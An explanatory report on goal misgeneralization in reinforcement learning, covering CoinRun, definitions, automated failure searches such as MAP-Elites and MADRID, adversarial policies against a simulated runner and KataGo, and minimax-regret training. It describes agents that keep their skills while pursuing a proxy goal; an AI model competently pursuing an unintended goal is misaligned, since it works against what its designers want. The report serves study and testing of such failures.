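# Fitness functions that tell competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence

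## What separates an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a maze or a video game. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers. Designers write it to express the intended goal, which is what they want the agent to do. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

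Researchers usually train an agent on many generated levels, each a specific configuration of the environment, such as one maze layout. The return of a policy in a level is the total reward it collects there, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Some levels offer more reward than others, so a low return does not necessarily mean that the policy played badly. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the policy's return from the best return achievable in the level. A policy that collects 4 has a regret of 6 if the best achievable return is 10, and a regret of 0 if the best achievable return is 4.

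Trained agents eventually meet situations unlike those they trained on, and policies that did well in training often do badly after such a distribution shift. The agent may stop acting competently, which is a capability failure, or it may keep its skills but use them for something the designers didn't want, which is goal misgeneralization.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it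 at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels capably, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

In training, the agent earned the same reward whether it learned "get the coin" or "go right", because both goals called for the same behaviour. "Go right" is here a proxy goal, a different reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, far fewer test runs ended with the agent at the wall and the coin left behind, the outcome that Langosco and colleagues counted as goal misgeneralization.

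Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The original agent earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin, which suggests that it only collected coins it happened to run into. The moved coin has since become the standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to illustrate the concept.

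Shah and colleagues also produced both failures in a single agent. Other researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It earned a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. A partner bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the testers flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another test, they left the input normal but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its past rewards. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually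 have scored 0 or 1.

### Four attempts at a definition

In 2018, before anyone ran these experiments, AI safety researchers had already distinguished benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly; it may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous where the stakes are high, but they do not systematically work against what people want, whereas malign failures favour whatever goal the system has at people's expense.

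Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a test. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low but its behaviour there is still goal-directed, as with the CoinRun agent. Goal-directed means, roughly, that the policy looks more like it is pursuing some reward function than running an unoptimized routine, and the paper makes this precise by comparing the probabilities of the two explanations.

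Shah and colleagues require slightly more. The agent's behaviour in the test must be consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one, and the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. By "capable" they mean that someone could quickly tune the model to do the task well there, perhaps with a better prompt or a little further training, compared with the effort of learning it from scratch. They call this a provisional definition. Its advantage is that it fits any learning system, including those trained without rewards.

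A hypothetical case shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose a tester puts the coin on a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump no training level required, and teaching it this jump would take about as long as training a new agent. The agent runs to the end of the level as usual. By the test of Langosco and colleagues, this is goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the run is purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have got the coin even if that had been its goal. Their stricter test seems better for finding out whether the goal is at fault, but it takes more work, since the tester has to try retuning the agent as well as watch it.

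A more formal version appears in Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent's objective its utility function, and their agent misgeneralizes if two things hold:

1. Under every training distribution, its policy is optimal for the training objective.
2. Under the new distributions, its policy is optimal for some other utility function and very suboptimal for the intended one.

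They also prove why training alone does not determine which goal a capable agent will pursue. A training environment is ambiguous if two utility functions make exactly the same policies optimal throughout it, as "get the coin" and "go right" more or less do in CoinRun. If the second function diverges badly from the first somewhere outside training, a training method that does not favor any fully capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the second.

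Taken literally, the formal version is both too strict and too loose to use on real agents. It is too strict because it requires optimal behaviour, so a CoinRun agent that runs for the wall but dies on the way in one level out of ten would not count. The more serious problem is that the second condition doesn't limit what the "other utility function" can be. The agent that got stuck near the top of the map, for example, is a flawless optimizer of a utility function that rewards visiting the correct spheres when the image is upright and staying put when it is upside down. With enough freedom in choosing the goal, every breakdown counts as competent pursuit of something. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a *non-trivial* task on which the model scores near the optimum, and Langosco and colleagues by starting from a given set of possible reward functions with a probability for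 each. Either way, somebody has to decide which goals are worth considering before the two failures can be told apart.

One might expect an agent with the wrong goal to fail the same way each time, and an incompetent agent to fail in different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a measure for language models. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that recurs across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, and they interpret errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A model that picks the same wrong option 30 times out of 30 scores 0, and one whose error is all variance scores 1. In their tests on models from 2025, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned.

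The measurement may be sound, but it doesn't always separate a wrong goal from incompetence. One would expect an agent with the wrong goal to be consistent, but an incompetent agent can be consistent too. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every input comes out as extremely coherent, and so does a rock. The sphere agent with the flipped image would also come out as coherent if it got stuck in the same place every time.

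### Why the difference matters

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while a capability failure risks accidents. The sphere agent supports this on a small scale, since it kept its skills and did much worse than it would have by standing still.

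The remedies can differ as well, and may even conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what state will follow from a given state and action, and a learned reward model, which estimates how good each state is. The agent uses the transition model to predict where several courses of action will lead, and the reward model to choose among them. Improving the transition model should make capability failures rarer, because the agent foresees consequences better. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, better foresight helps the agent pursue the wrong outcomes more effectively. For the sphere agent, better navigation would mean following the anti-expert more closely and collecting more penalties. Developers who treat every failure as a lack of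 skill could therefore make some failures worse by fixing others.

The two kinds of failure can need opposite remedies, but they do not always. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets to themselves and then plan towards them. Its remedy is to train the agent to judge better whether it can reach a proposed target. That judgement depends on the agent's understanding of its own abilities, so improving it reduces capability failures and also makes the agent less likely to favour a problematic target.

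### Where the line blurs

From the start, the distinction between benign and malign failures came with the caveat that some failures can fit either label. A system might predict what a person wants and then search all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search will put its full power into a goal that conflicts with what the person wants. The predictor's error is one of competence, but the system as a whole fails malignly, so the label depends on which of the two is being judged.

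Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, raises the converse problem that, in realistic settings, a wrong goal may often bring a capability failure with it. Her example is an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to label a picture malignant if it contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues list the same classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the wrong goal and image feature detection as the skill that survived. Hadshar considers the classifier's intended job, and notes that a system relying on rulers will fail to predict malignancy on more varied pictures. Both descriptions are accurate, because the definitions don't specify whether competence means reading images or diagnosing lesions.

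Hadshar argues that if badly wrong goals tend to show up as poor performance, developers are unlikely to deploy the systems that have them. That holds for a classifier tested on varied pictures before release, but it is less reassuring for agents like the one in CoinRun, whose performance looks perfect until the coin moves. She also judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, since the known examples were few and all came from demonstrations. Systematic work has since grown. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with more than 100 different training pipelines and tested each on over 250 environments outside its training distribution. Her other complaint was that an observer sees what the agent does and has to infer the goal, if there is one. This still applies to any test based on behaviour.

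### What a fitness function is for

Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun failure because they suspected it and moved the coin themselves. This manual approach does not scale. Shah and colleagues drew their CoinRun training levels from the first 99,999,999 that the generator produces, and nobody can watch an agent play them all, let alone the levels beyond them. The alternative is an automated search, in which a program generates some levels, runs the policy in each, scores each level, keeps the highest-scoring ones, alters them slightly and repeats the cycle, perhaps for thousands of rounds. The score is the fitness function, a term borrowed from evolutionary computation. It is the search's only guidance, so the search will produce more of whatever raises it.

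Low return does not distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. Take two CoinRun levels in which a perfect player would collect 10. In level A the agent runs into the first enemy and dies. In level B it clears every obstacle, passes the coin and stops at the far wall. The return is 0 in both, so a search that scores levels by low return ranks them equally, and if levels that kill the agent are easier to generate than levels that expose its goal, the search will collect mostly deaths. Researchers who study agents by hand face the same ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes low return as a sign of a wrong goal, and justifies this by checking separately that the policy is still pursuing the proxy goal and has not merely become incapable. An automated search runs without a researcher to make that check, so to find levels like B, its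 fitness function has to measure what the agent did well.

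## What do automated searches for failures find?

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring levels tends to fill up with near-copies of one failure. Testers who want to see the range of an agent's failures can use a quality-diversity search instead, which keeps the highest-scoring example of each of many different kinds. A widely used algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with the example of robot design. The user chooses a fitness function, such as the robot's speed, and a descriptor, which is a short list of features such as height and weight. The descriptor defines a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The algorithm then works as follows:

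1. Generate some random designs, simulate each one, and put it in the cell that matches its features. If two designs belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a copy of its design with a small random change, called a mutation.
3. Simulate the new design to measure its features and its speed.
4. If the cell for those features is empty, put the new design there. If not, replace the occupant only if the new design is faster.
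5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of features. A mutated design may land in a different cell from its parent, so a good tall robot can produce a good short one. Some cells stay empty because no such robot is physically possible or the search never found one.

The fitness function selects the best design from each group of designs with similar descriptors. If the descriptor is weight, a slow, heavy robot keeps its place however fast the light ones become.

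To test a trained agent, researchers keep its policy fixed and search over levels. The descriptor determines which kinds of level or behaviour the search distinguishes, and the fitness function determines which level it keeps of each kind. Suppose a tester searches CoinRun levels with the coin's horizontal position as the descriptor and low return as the fitness. The cell for "coin in the middle" holds a level where the agent dies in nine runs out of ten and gets the coin once, for an average return of 1. A mutation then produces a level in the same cell where the agent clears every obstacle but runs past the coin in eight runs and bumps into it in two, for an average return of 2. The search discards the new level because its return is higher, although that level reveals more about the agent's goal.

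With a different descriptor, such as where the agent ended up, the two levels would go into different cells and both would be kept. A good descriptor can therefore preserve a failure that the fitness function ranks low. But the tester has to think to record that the agent reached the wall, which is easier for someone who already suspects it is heading there.

### Where a search for low return ends up

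The first problem with low return as a fitness function is that no agent can score well in an impossible level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in generating training levels. In one experiment, a program called the adversary built mazes for an agent to solve, placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. An adversary rewarded for the agent's low return has an incentive to wall off the goal. Every policy gets 0 in such a maze, and building one requires no knowledge of the agent's weaknesses.

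In a second experiment, the agent controlled a simulated hopping robot, and the adversary could apply extra forces to its joints. The researchers first limited these forces to 0.1 of the agent's own strength, then raised the limit to the agent's full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once they removed the limit, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

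Testers can keep impossible levels out in several ways. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent on the same levels and rewarded the adversary for the gap between the two agents' returns, which estimates regret. If neither agent can reach the goal, the gap is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for an impossible level. A tester can also run a planner on each level and discard those it can't solve, or restrict the generator to solvable levels from the start.

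Removing impossible levels doesn't solve the second problem: levels that make the agent fail are easier to find than levels that expose its goal. A level can kill the CoinRun agent with a single obstacle it can't handle, anywhere on its path. To show that the agent's goal is to go right, the coin has to lie off the path and the agent has to be able to handle every obstacle. Adding a deadly enemy to such a level makes it useless as evidence about the goal, but does not raise the return. An agent with a proxy goal also tends to pick up some reward by accident, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs into a coin, so its failures look milder than an early death.

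This argument depends on the reward function. In CoinRun the return cannot fall below zero, so an agent that pursues the wrong goal scores no lower than one that dies early. But the sphere agent got a far lower return by following the anti-expert than it would have by doing nothing, so a search for low return would rank the anti-expert above the upside-down image. Such a search favours the failures that safety researchers are looking for when a wrong goal can do more damage than incompetence and the reward function penalises that damage.

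*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for failures in trained policies, with low return as the fitness. The search ran 5,000 tests in each of three environments: landing a spacecraft, walking a two-legged robot over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a grid. The walker's obstacles were spaced so that an optimal policy could pass them all. The search found up to 206% more faults than random testing for the lander, 30% more for the walker and up to 12% more for the taxi.

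The search's definition of a fault, however, covers few cases of competently pursuing the wrong goal. The lander fails if it crashes or flies out of view, the walker if its body hits the ground, and the taxi if it drives into a wall or attempts an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger it isn't carrying. A lander that settled gently in the wrong place would pass. The search found mostly crashes because it counted little else, so we cannot tell from its results how common the two kinds of failure are.

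### MADRID and the football team

A search that scored levels by regret gives better evidence, because the researchers watched the results and described what the agents did. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called MADRID and tested it on TiZero, a policy for a simulated game of eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, mostly by playing against itself, and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. It controls the ten outfield players, and the game's software controls the goalkeeper.

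A level in MADRID is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Mutation shifts these coordinates by small random amounts. The descriptor consists of the ball's position and a reference policy, which is another policy that plays the same level for comparison. The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells and used 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 were checkpoints, which are copies of TiZero saved earlier in its training, and three were simple bots that come with the game. The full grid therefore has 8,160 cells.

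Each level lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and ends when either side scores. A team gets 1 for scoring, -1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. To rate a level, MADRID has the reference policy play it against TiZero, then has TiZero play the same side against a copy of itself, and subtracts the second result from the first. It averages this difference over four repeats because the game is partly random.

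Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four repeats and draws the other, for an average of 0.75. TiZero, playing from the same position, concedes once and draws the rest, for an average of -0.25. The estimated regret is 0.75 - (-0.25) = 1. The maximum is 2, and one level in the published grid reached 1.75. For that to happen, either the reference policy scored in all four repeats and TiZero conceded in three, or the reference policy scored in three and TiZero conceded in all four, with the remaining repeat a draw.

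On random starting positions, TiZero's average estimated regret was slightly negative because it was better than all the reference policies. A nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero in around 90% of the levels MADRID generated. The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of these levels, and most of the rest ended without a goal. The search found high-regret levels all over the pitch, and regret tended to be highest where the reference policy started with the ball near TiZero's goal. A comparison search that drew new random levels instead of mutating good ones did about as well at first but then fell behind.

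These figures show that TiZero had many weaknesses, but not what kind. High regret means only that another policy did better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that if a policy ignores the intended goal, the levels with the highest regret will include distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal well means doing badly on the intended one. But a policy that simply breaks down also has high regret. Some of the scores are probably also inflated, since four repeats are few and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will keep some that were high by chance.

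The written descriptions give more information about causes. Samvelyan and colleagues looked through the highest-ranking levels and described eleven types of failure, but did not sort them into wrong goals and lost abilities. The readings in the last column below are this report's own judgement, based on those descriptions.

| Failure | What TiZero did | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confused behaviour | Ran up and down with the ball in an endless loop | Breakdown |
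| Hesitation | Waited to shoot until the goalkeeper or a defender took the ball | Lack of skill |
| Poor shooting position | Shot from a narrow angle instead of moving towards the centre | Lack of skill |
| Shooting while running | Kept sprinting as it shot, and missed easy chances | Lack of skill |
| Slow opponents | Tried to block a walking attacker instead of tackling, and let him through | Lack of skill |
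| Poor defending | Left an attacker room to shoot | Lack of skill |
| Missed chance | Ran back from a ball that it could have reached first | Lack of skill |
| Offside passes | Passed to teammates who were clearly offside | Undecided |
| Own goals | Shot into its own net | Undecided |
| Reluctance to pass | Ran on and shot instead of passing to a better-placed teammate | Undecided |
| Team retreat | Ran back with the whole team while the ball was near the opponent's goal | Undecided |

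Seven of the eleven look like capability failures. In most of these, TiZero seems to pursue the same goals as a good team, but does so badly. The player running in a loop doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal.

The other four failures could come from either a wrong goal or incompetence. The offside passes are purposeful and would be good play without the offside rule. TiZero may be trying to get the ball to its most advanced player whatever the rules, or it may be trying to score with a poor grasp of the rules. Both lead to the same pass in these levels. Similarly, its reluctance to pass could come from valuing its own shots over the team's goals or from being unable to judge who is better placed. There is some reason to suspect a wrong goal, because TiZero was trained with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the final result. Agents can come to pursue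 such steps for their own sake, but the paper does not examine whether this happened here.

The own goals are the most striking finding, but a few examples aren't enough to show what caused them. A tester could start the ball at many points near TiZero's own net and put a defender in the way. If TiZero went around the defender to score an own goal from most of these points, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the wrong objective, perhaps "shoot at the nearest net". If a small shift in one player's position made it turn around and attack the other net, the own goals would look more like incompetence.

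Even if every reading in the table is right, the table doesn't show what share of TiZero's failures are failures of skill. Seven of the eleven entries are, but the list counts types rather than levels and comes from the top of the ranking. The only indication of frequency is that hesitation was the most common failure in levels where the simple bots did better. The descriptor doesn't give the share either, because it sorts failures by where the ball was and which policy did better, not by what TiZero was doing.

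### Has anyone sorted the failures by cause?

A different kind of search, in which an opponent learns to beat a fixed agent, gives the clearest test of a cause. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker, rewarding it only for winning, with less than 3% as much training as the runner. It won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

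To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker but lost 78% against a normal blocker, so seeing the opponent is normally useful. Activity in the runner's neural network also differed more from normal play when it faced the new blocker than when it faced a randomly moving opponent. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the defeats, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in this environment.

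The search had found a way to confuse the runner, so this is a capability failure under every definition researchers have proposed. Samvelyan and colleagues cite a similar attack on KataGo, a leading Go program. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although amateur players could easily beat the attackers.

Both attacks trained an opponent to win, so it is unsurprising that they found ways to make the victim play badly. They don't show that searches over ordinary levels also find mostly confusion. But those searches can use the same method as the blinding experiment, which is to change only the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away.

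Most searches don't distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. The older ones treat failure as yes-or-no. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a search stops as soon as it finds one catastrophic outcome. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues looked for the settings in which agents with high average performance do worst.

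Recent work pays more attention to the variety of failures, but its measures do not separate them by cause. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) distinguishes failures that cluster in one region of the input space from failures scattered across it. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) measures how severe and how widespread failures are. For a four-legged robot, it counts a test as a failure if the average error in following the commanded velocity exceeds 0.7, so a robot that stops and one that walks steadily in the wrong direction could both be counted.

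Other researchers group failures by what the agent did, which is closer to what is needed. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) clusters the recorded runs and counts the clusters, and *DreamTest* (2026) likewise compares methods by how many distinct failure behaviours they find. In CoinRun, a run that ends at the first enemy and one that ends at the far wall would probably land in different clusters, but somebody would still have to inspect each cluster and decide what it shows. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing self-driving systems, makes this practical by reducing about 200 failures to about 12 patterns per system, such as unsafe lane changes. The researchers inspected the patterns by hand and found that unsafe behaviour by the tested car, not the scenario, was responsible. This doesn't explain the behaviour, since an unsafe lane change could come from misjudging a gap or from giving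 speed too much weight.

The closest thing to a count of failures by cause covers ordinary robot runs rather than a search. *Failing Forward* (2026) sampled 150 failed episodes and labelled each with its root cause, defined as the earliest meaningful failure event. Failed grasps were the largest group. A rarer label, "target confusion", sounds the most like pursuit of a wrong goal, although a robot can also go for the wrong object because it has misidentified it. This suggests that clumsiness is the more common problem in that task. It is weak evidence about what a search would find, because a search can make rare failures common if its fitness function rewards them.

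The claim that automated searches mostly find incompetence therefore has uneven support. Experiments show that rewarding a search when the agent's return is low can produce impossible tasks, and that an opponent trained to win can succeed by confusing its victim. The claim that searches over solvable levels mostly find breakdowns rests on the argument about which levels are easier to generate, and descriptions of TiZero's failures give it some support. No one appears to have published a count of how many of the failures a search finds come from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of ability.

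The failures a search finds would also depend on the agent and the level generator. With the CoinRun agent, a search that could move the coin but not add enemies would probably find little except goal misgeneralization, even with low return as its fitness function. If it could add enemies but not move the coin, it would find only levels where the agent dies.

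## Does scoring by regret tell the two failures apart?

MADRID, the football search, ranked its levels by estimated regret. Written as a formula, regret shows why that score could not have sorted the failures by cause:

regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy, V(π, θ) is π's expected return in θ under the intended reward function, and π* is the policy that does best in θ.

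Take a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. With a discount factor of 0.999, each extra step shrinks the reward by a tenth of a percent. If the shortest route takes 21 steps, the best achievable return is 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 0.98. In training, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner. Now suppose the mouse fails in three mazes:

- Walls seal off the cheese. The best achievable return is 0, the mouse gets 0, and its regret is 0.
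- The cheese is 21 steps away. The mouse wanders in circles until time runs out and gets 0. Its regret is 0.98.
- The cheese is again 21 steps away. The mouse runs straight to the empty corner, stays there and gets 0. Its regret is 0.98.

A search for low return would rank all three mazes equally, but scoring by regret rules out the first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the source of the mouse example, also tests searches for training levels that use low return instead of regret. In most runs, about 80% of the levels these searches kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels the generator ordinarily produced. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

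Regret cannot distinguish the second maze from the third, even if it is measured more accurately. The formula uses only the intended reward function, which gives zero reward both for wandering and for reaching an empty corner.

### Which levels can expose a proxy goal?

The paper sorts levels by comparing the intended goal with a given proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. For example, when the cheese is in the top-left corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so a mouse that seeks the corner still gets the best return on the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than some amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing,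 because a mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

Because of the words "at least one", some distinguishing mazes are weak tests. Suppose walls seal off the corner but leave the cheese within reach. The mouse can't achieve the proxy goal, so every policy is equally good at it, including those that avoid the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, and it is useful in training because it rewards going for the cheese. But it is weak evidence about what a trained mouse is after, since a mouse that wants the corner can't get there. A tester would need to add the condition that the agent can achieve the proxy goal.

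### Why minimax regret excludes a proxy goal

Ordinary training tries to maximise average return over a fixed mix of levels. The paper's alternative, minimax regret, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The worst case is the mix of levels an adversary would choose, after seeing the policy, to make the policy's average regret as high as possible. Since real training never reaches a perfect optimum, the paper proves a theorem about each objective for policies within a tolerance, ε, of the best.

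Theorem 1 covers ordinary training. If the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix is at most ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly at the expense of the intended one. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, one training level in 200 is distinguishing, and ε is 0.01. A mouse that always heads for the corner plays the other 199 levels perfectly and loses at most 1 on the remaining one, so its average return is within 0.005 of the best, inside the tolerance. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 on each, its average return there will be more than 0.45 below the best. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. Whether training produces it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

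Theorem 2 says that every policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix it meets later. The proof is short:

1. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within 0.01 of that optimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix that the adversary could choose.
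3. The mix that the agent meets after training is one of these.

The corner-seeking mouse fails this standard because the adversary can choose to use only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and the mouse's regret in those mazes is above 0.5. This is true however rare those mazes were in the original training mix.

The proof never uses the proxy goal. It bounds the policy's total shortfall on the intended goal, whatever the cause, so it would exclude a mouse that gets lost in winding corridors for the same reason as one that pursues the corner. This makes the guarantee broad, but the theorem doesn't show which of the two failures an adversary has found.

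The guarantee also depends on how good the adversary is and on what the agent can see. If the adversary's mix falls short of the worst one by some amount, the bound loosens by the same amount. An agent that can't see the whole level may have regret that no training could remove. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the mouse can't tell which, and it gets one try. Always picking the left door gives a regret of 0 in one version and about 1 in the other, and choosing at random gives about 0.5 in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how, during training, the adversary ends up choosing only levels where regret can't fall any further, and learning stagnates. A tester who searches by regret would find these levels too, although they reveal neither a wrong goal nor a lack of skill.

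### The experiments in three mazes

To test the theory, the researchers built three maze environments on a 13-by-13 grid, modelled on ones that Langosco and colleagues used. The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed for its agents to generalise correctly.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
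| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. They compared ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the mix, with two methods that choose levels by regret. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay (PLR), draws new levels from the mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains only on the stored levels. The other, ACCEL, also edits copies of stored levels and keeps the copies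 with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits could add walls or move the mouse, for example, but they could not move the cheese or otherwise turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Each method needed an estimate of the best achievable return. The researchers wrote an exact solver for each game and also tried a simpler estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved in that level during training.

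In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. ACCEL with the exact solver avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three environments at every nonzero share of these levels, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with the regret estimate that takes less computation was the least robust of the regret-based methods. Except in one set-up in Keys and Chests, these methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the mix, as expected from Theorem 2. That training share fell as distinguishing levels became rarer in the mix, because a method that stores and copies levels must first come across a distinguishing one.

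Longer training did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training ran for 1.5 billion steps, and at the lowest shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The thresholds depend on the design of the environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which biased the agent towards the dish. When the researchers encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The 1% figure therefore reflects this bias, and an agent with a stronger bias towards its proxy goal would probably need more than 1%.

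The regret-based agents also failed sometimes. The researchers tested an agent from each method in one maze, with the cheese in 122 positions. The better methods handled more positions, but some agents failed when the cheese was in particular places.

### Can a search find distinguishing levels that nobody supplied?

In the main experiments, the regret-based methods had no distinguishing levels to select when the training mix contained none. The researchers then let ACCEL edit levels more freely. After eleven changes to the walls or the mouse's starting position, the twelfth edit moved the cheese to a random place. In Keys and Chests, the twelfth edit made either keys or chests scarce, chosen by coin flip. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none, which was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization.

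This may be the paper's most encouraging result for testers. The search found levels that exposed the proxy goal, reaching the corner, without any description of that goal. It moved the cheese at random, and regret rose when the mouse ran the wrong way.

But the search could move the cheese only because a designer had allowed it to. That takes little foresight, since a designer might routinely vary the position of every object. The edit for Keys and Chests takes more foresight, because switching between scarce keys and scarce chests is exactly the change that separates the intended goal from the proxy goal. A designer who didn't suspect the agent of hoarding keys might not have thought of it.

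### When nobody knows the best return

The one clear failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the estimate of the best return that takes less compute. The mouse needs a key for every chest, so it can open at most three chests in either kind of level. It will sometimes open three by luck when there are ten chests, but this is much less likely when there are only three.

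A hypothetical example shows how this misleads the search. Without discounting, each opened chest counts as 1. In a non-distinguishing level, the mouse once opened three chests and now opens two on average, so the estimated regret is 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. In a distinguishing level, it spends its time on keys and has never opened more than one chest. If it still opens one, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The search therefore keeps the first level and drops the second. The exact solver avoids this error by using shortest paths to compute the return of each of 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, then taking the highest. This works in a small game with known rules, but few realistic environments would allow it.

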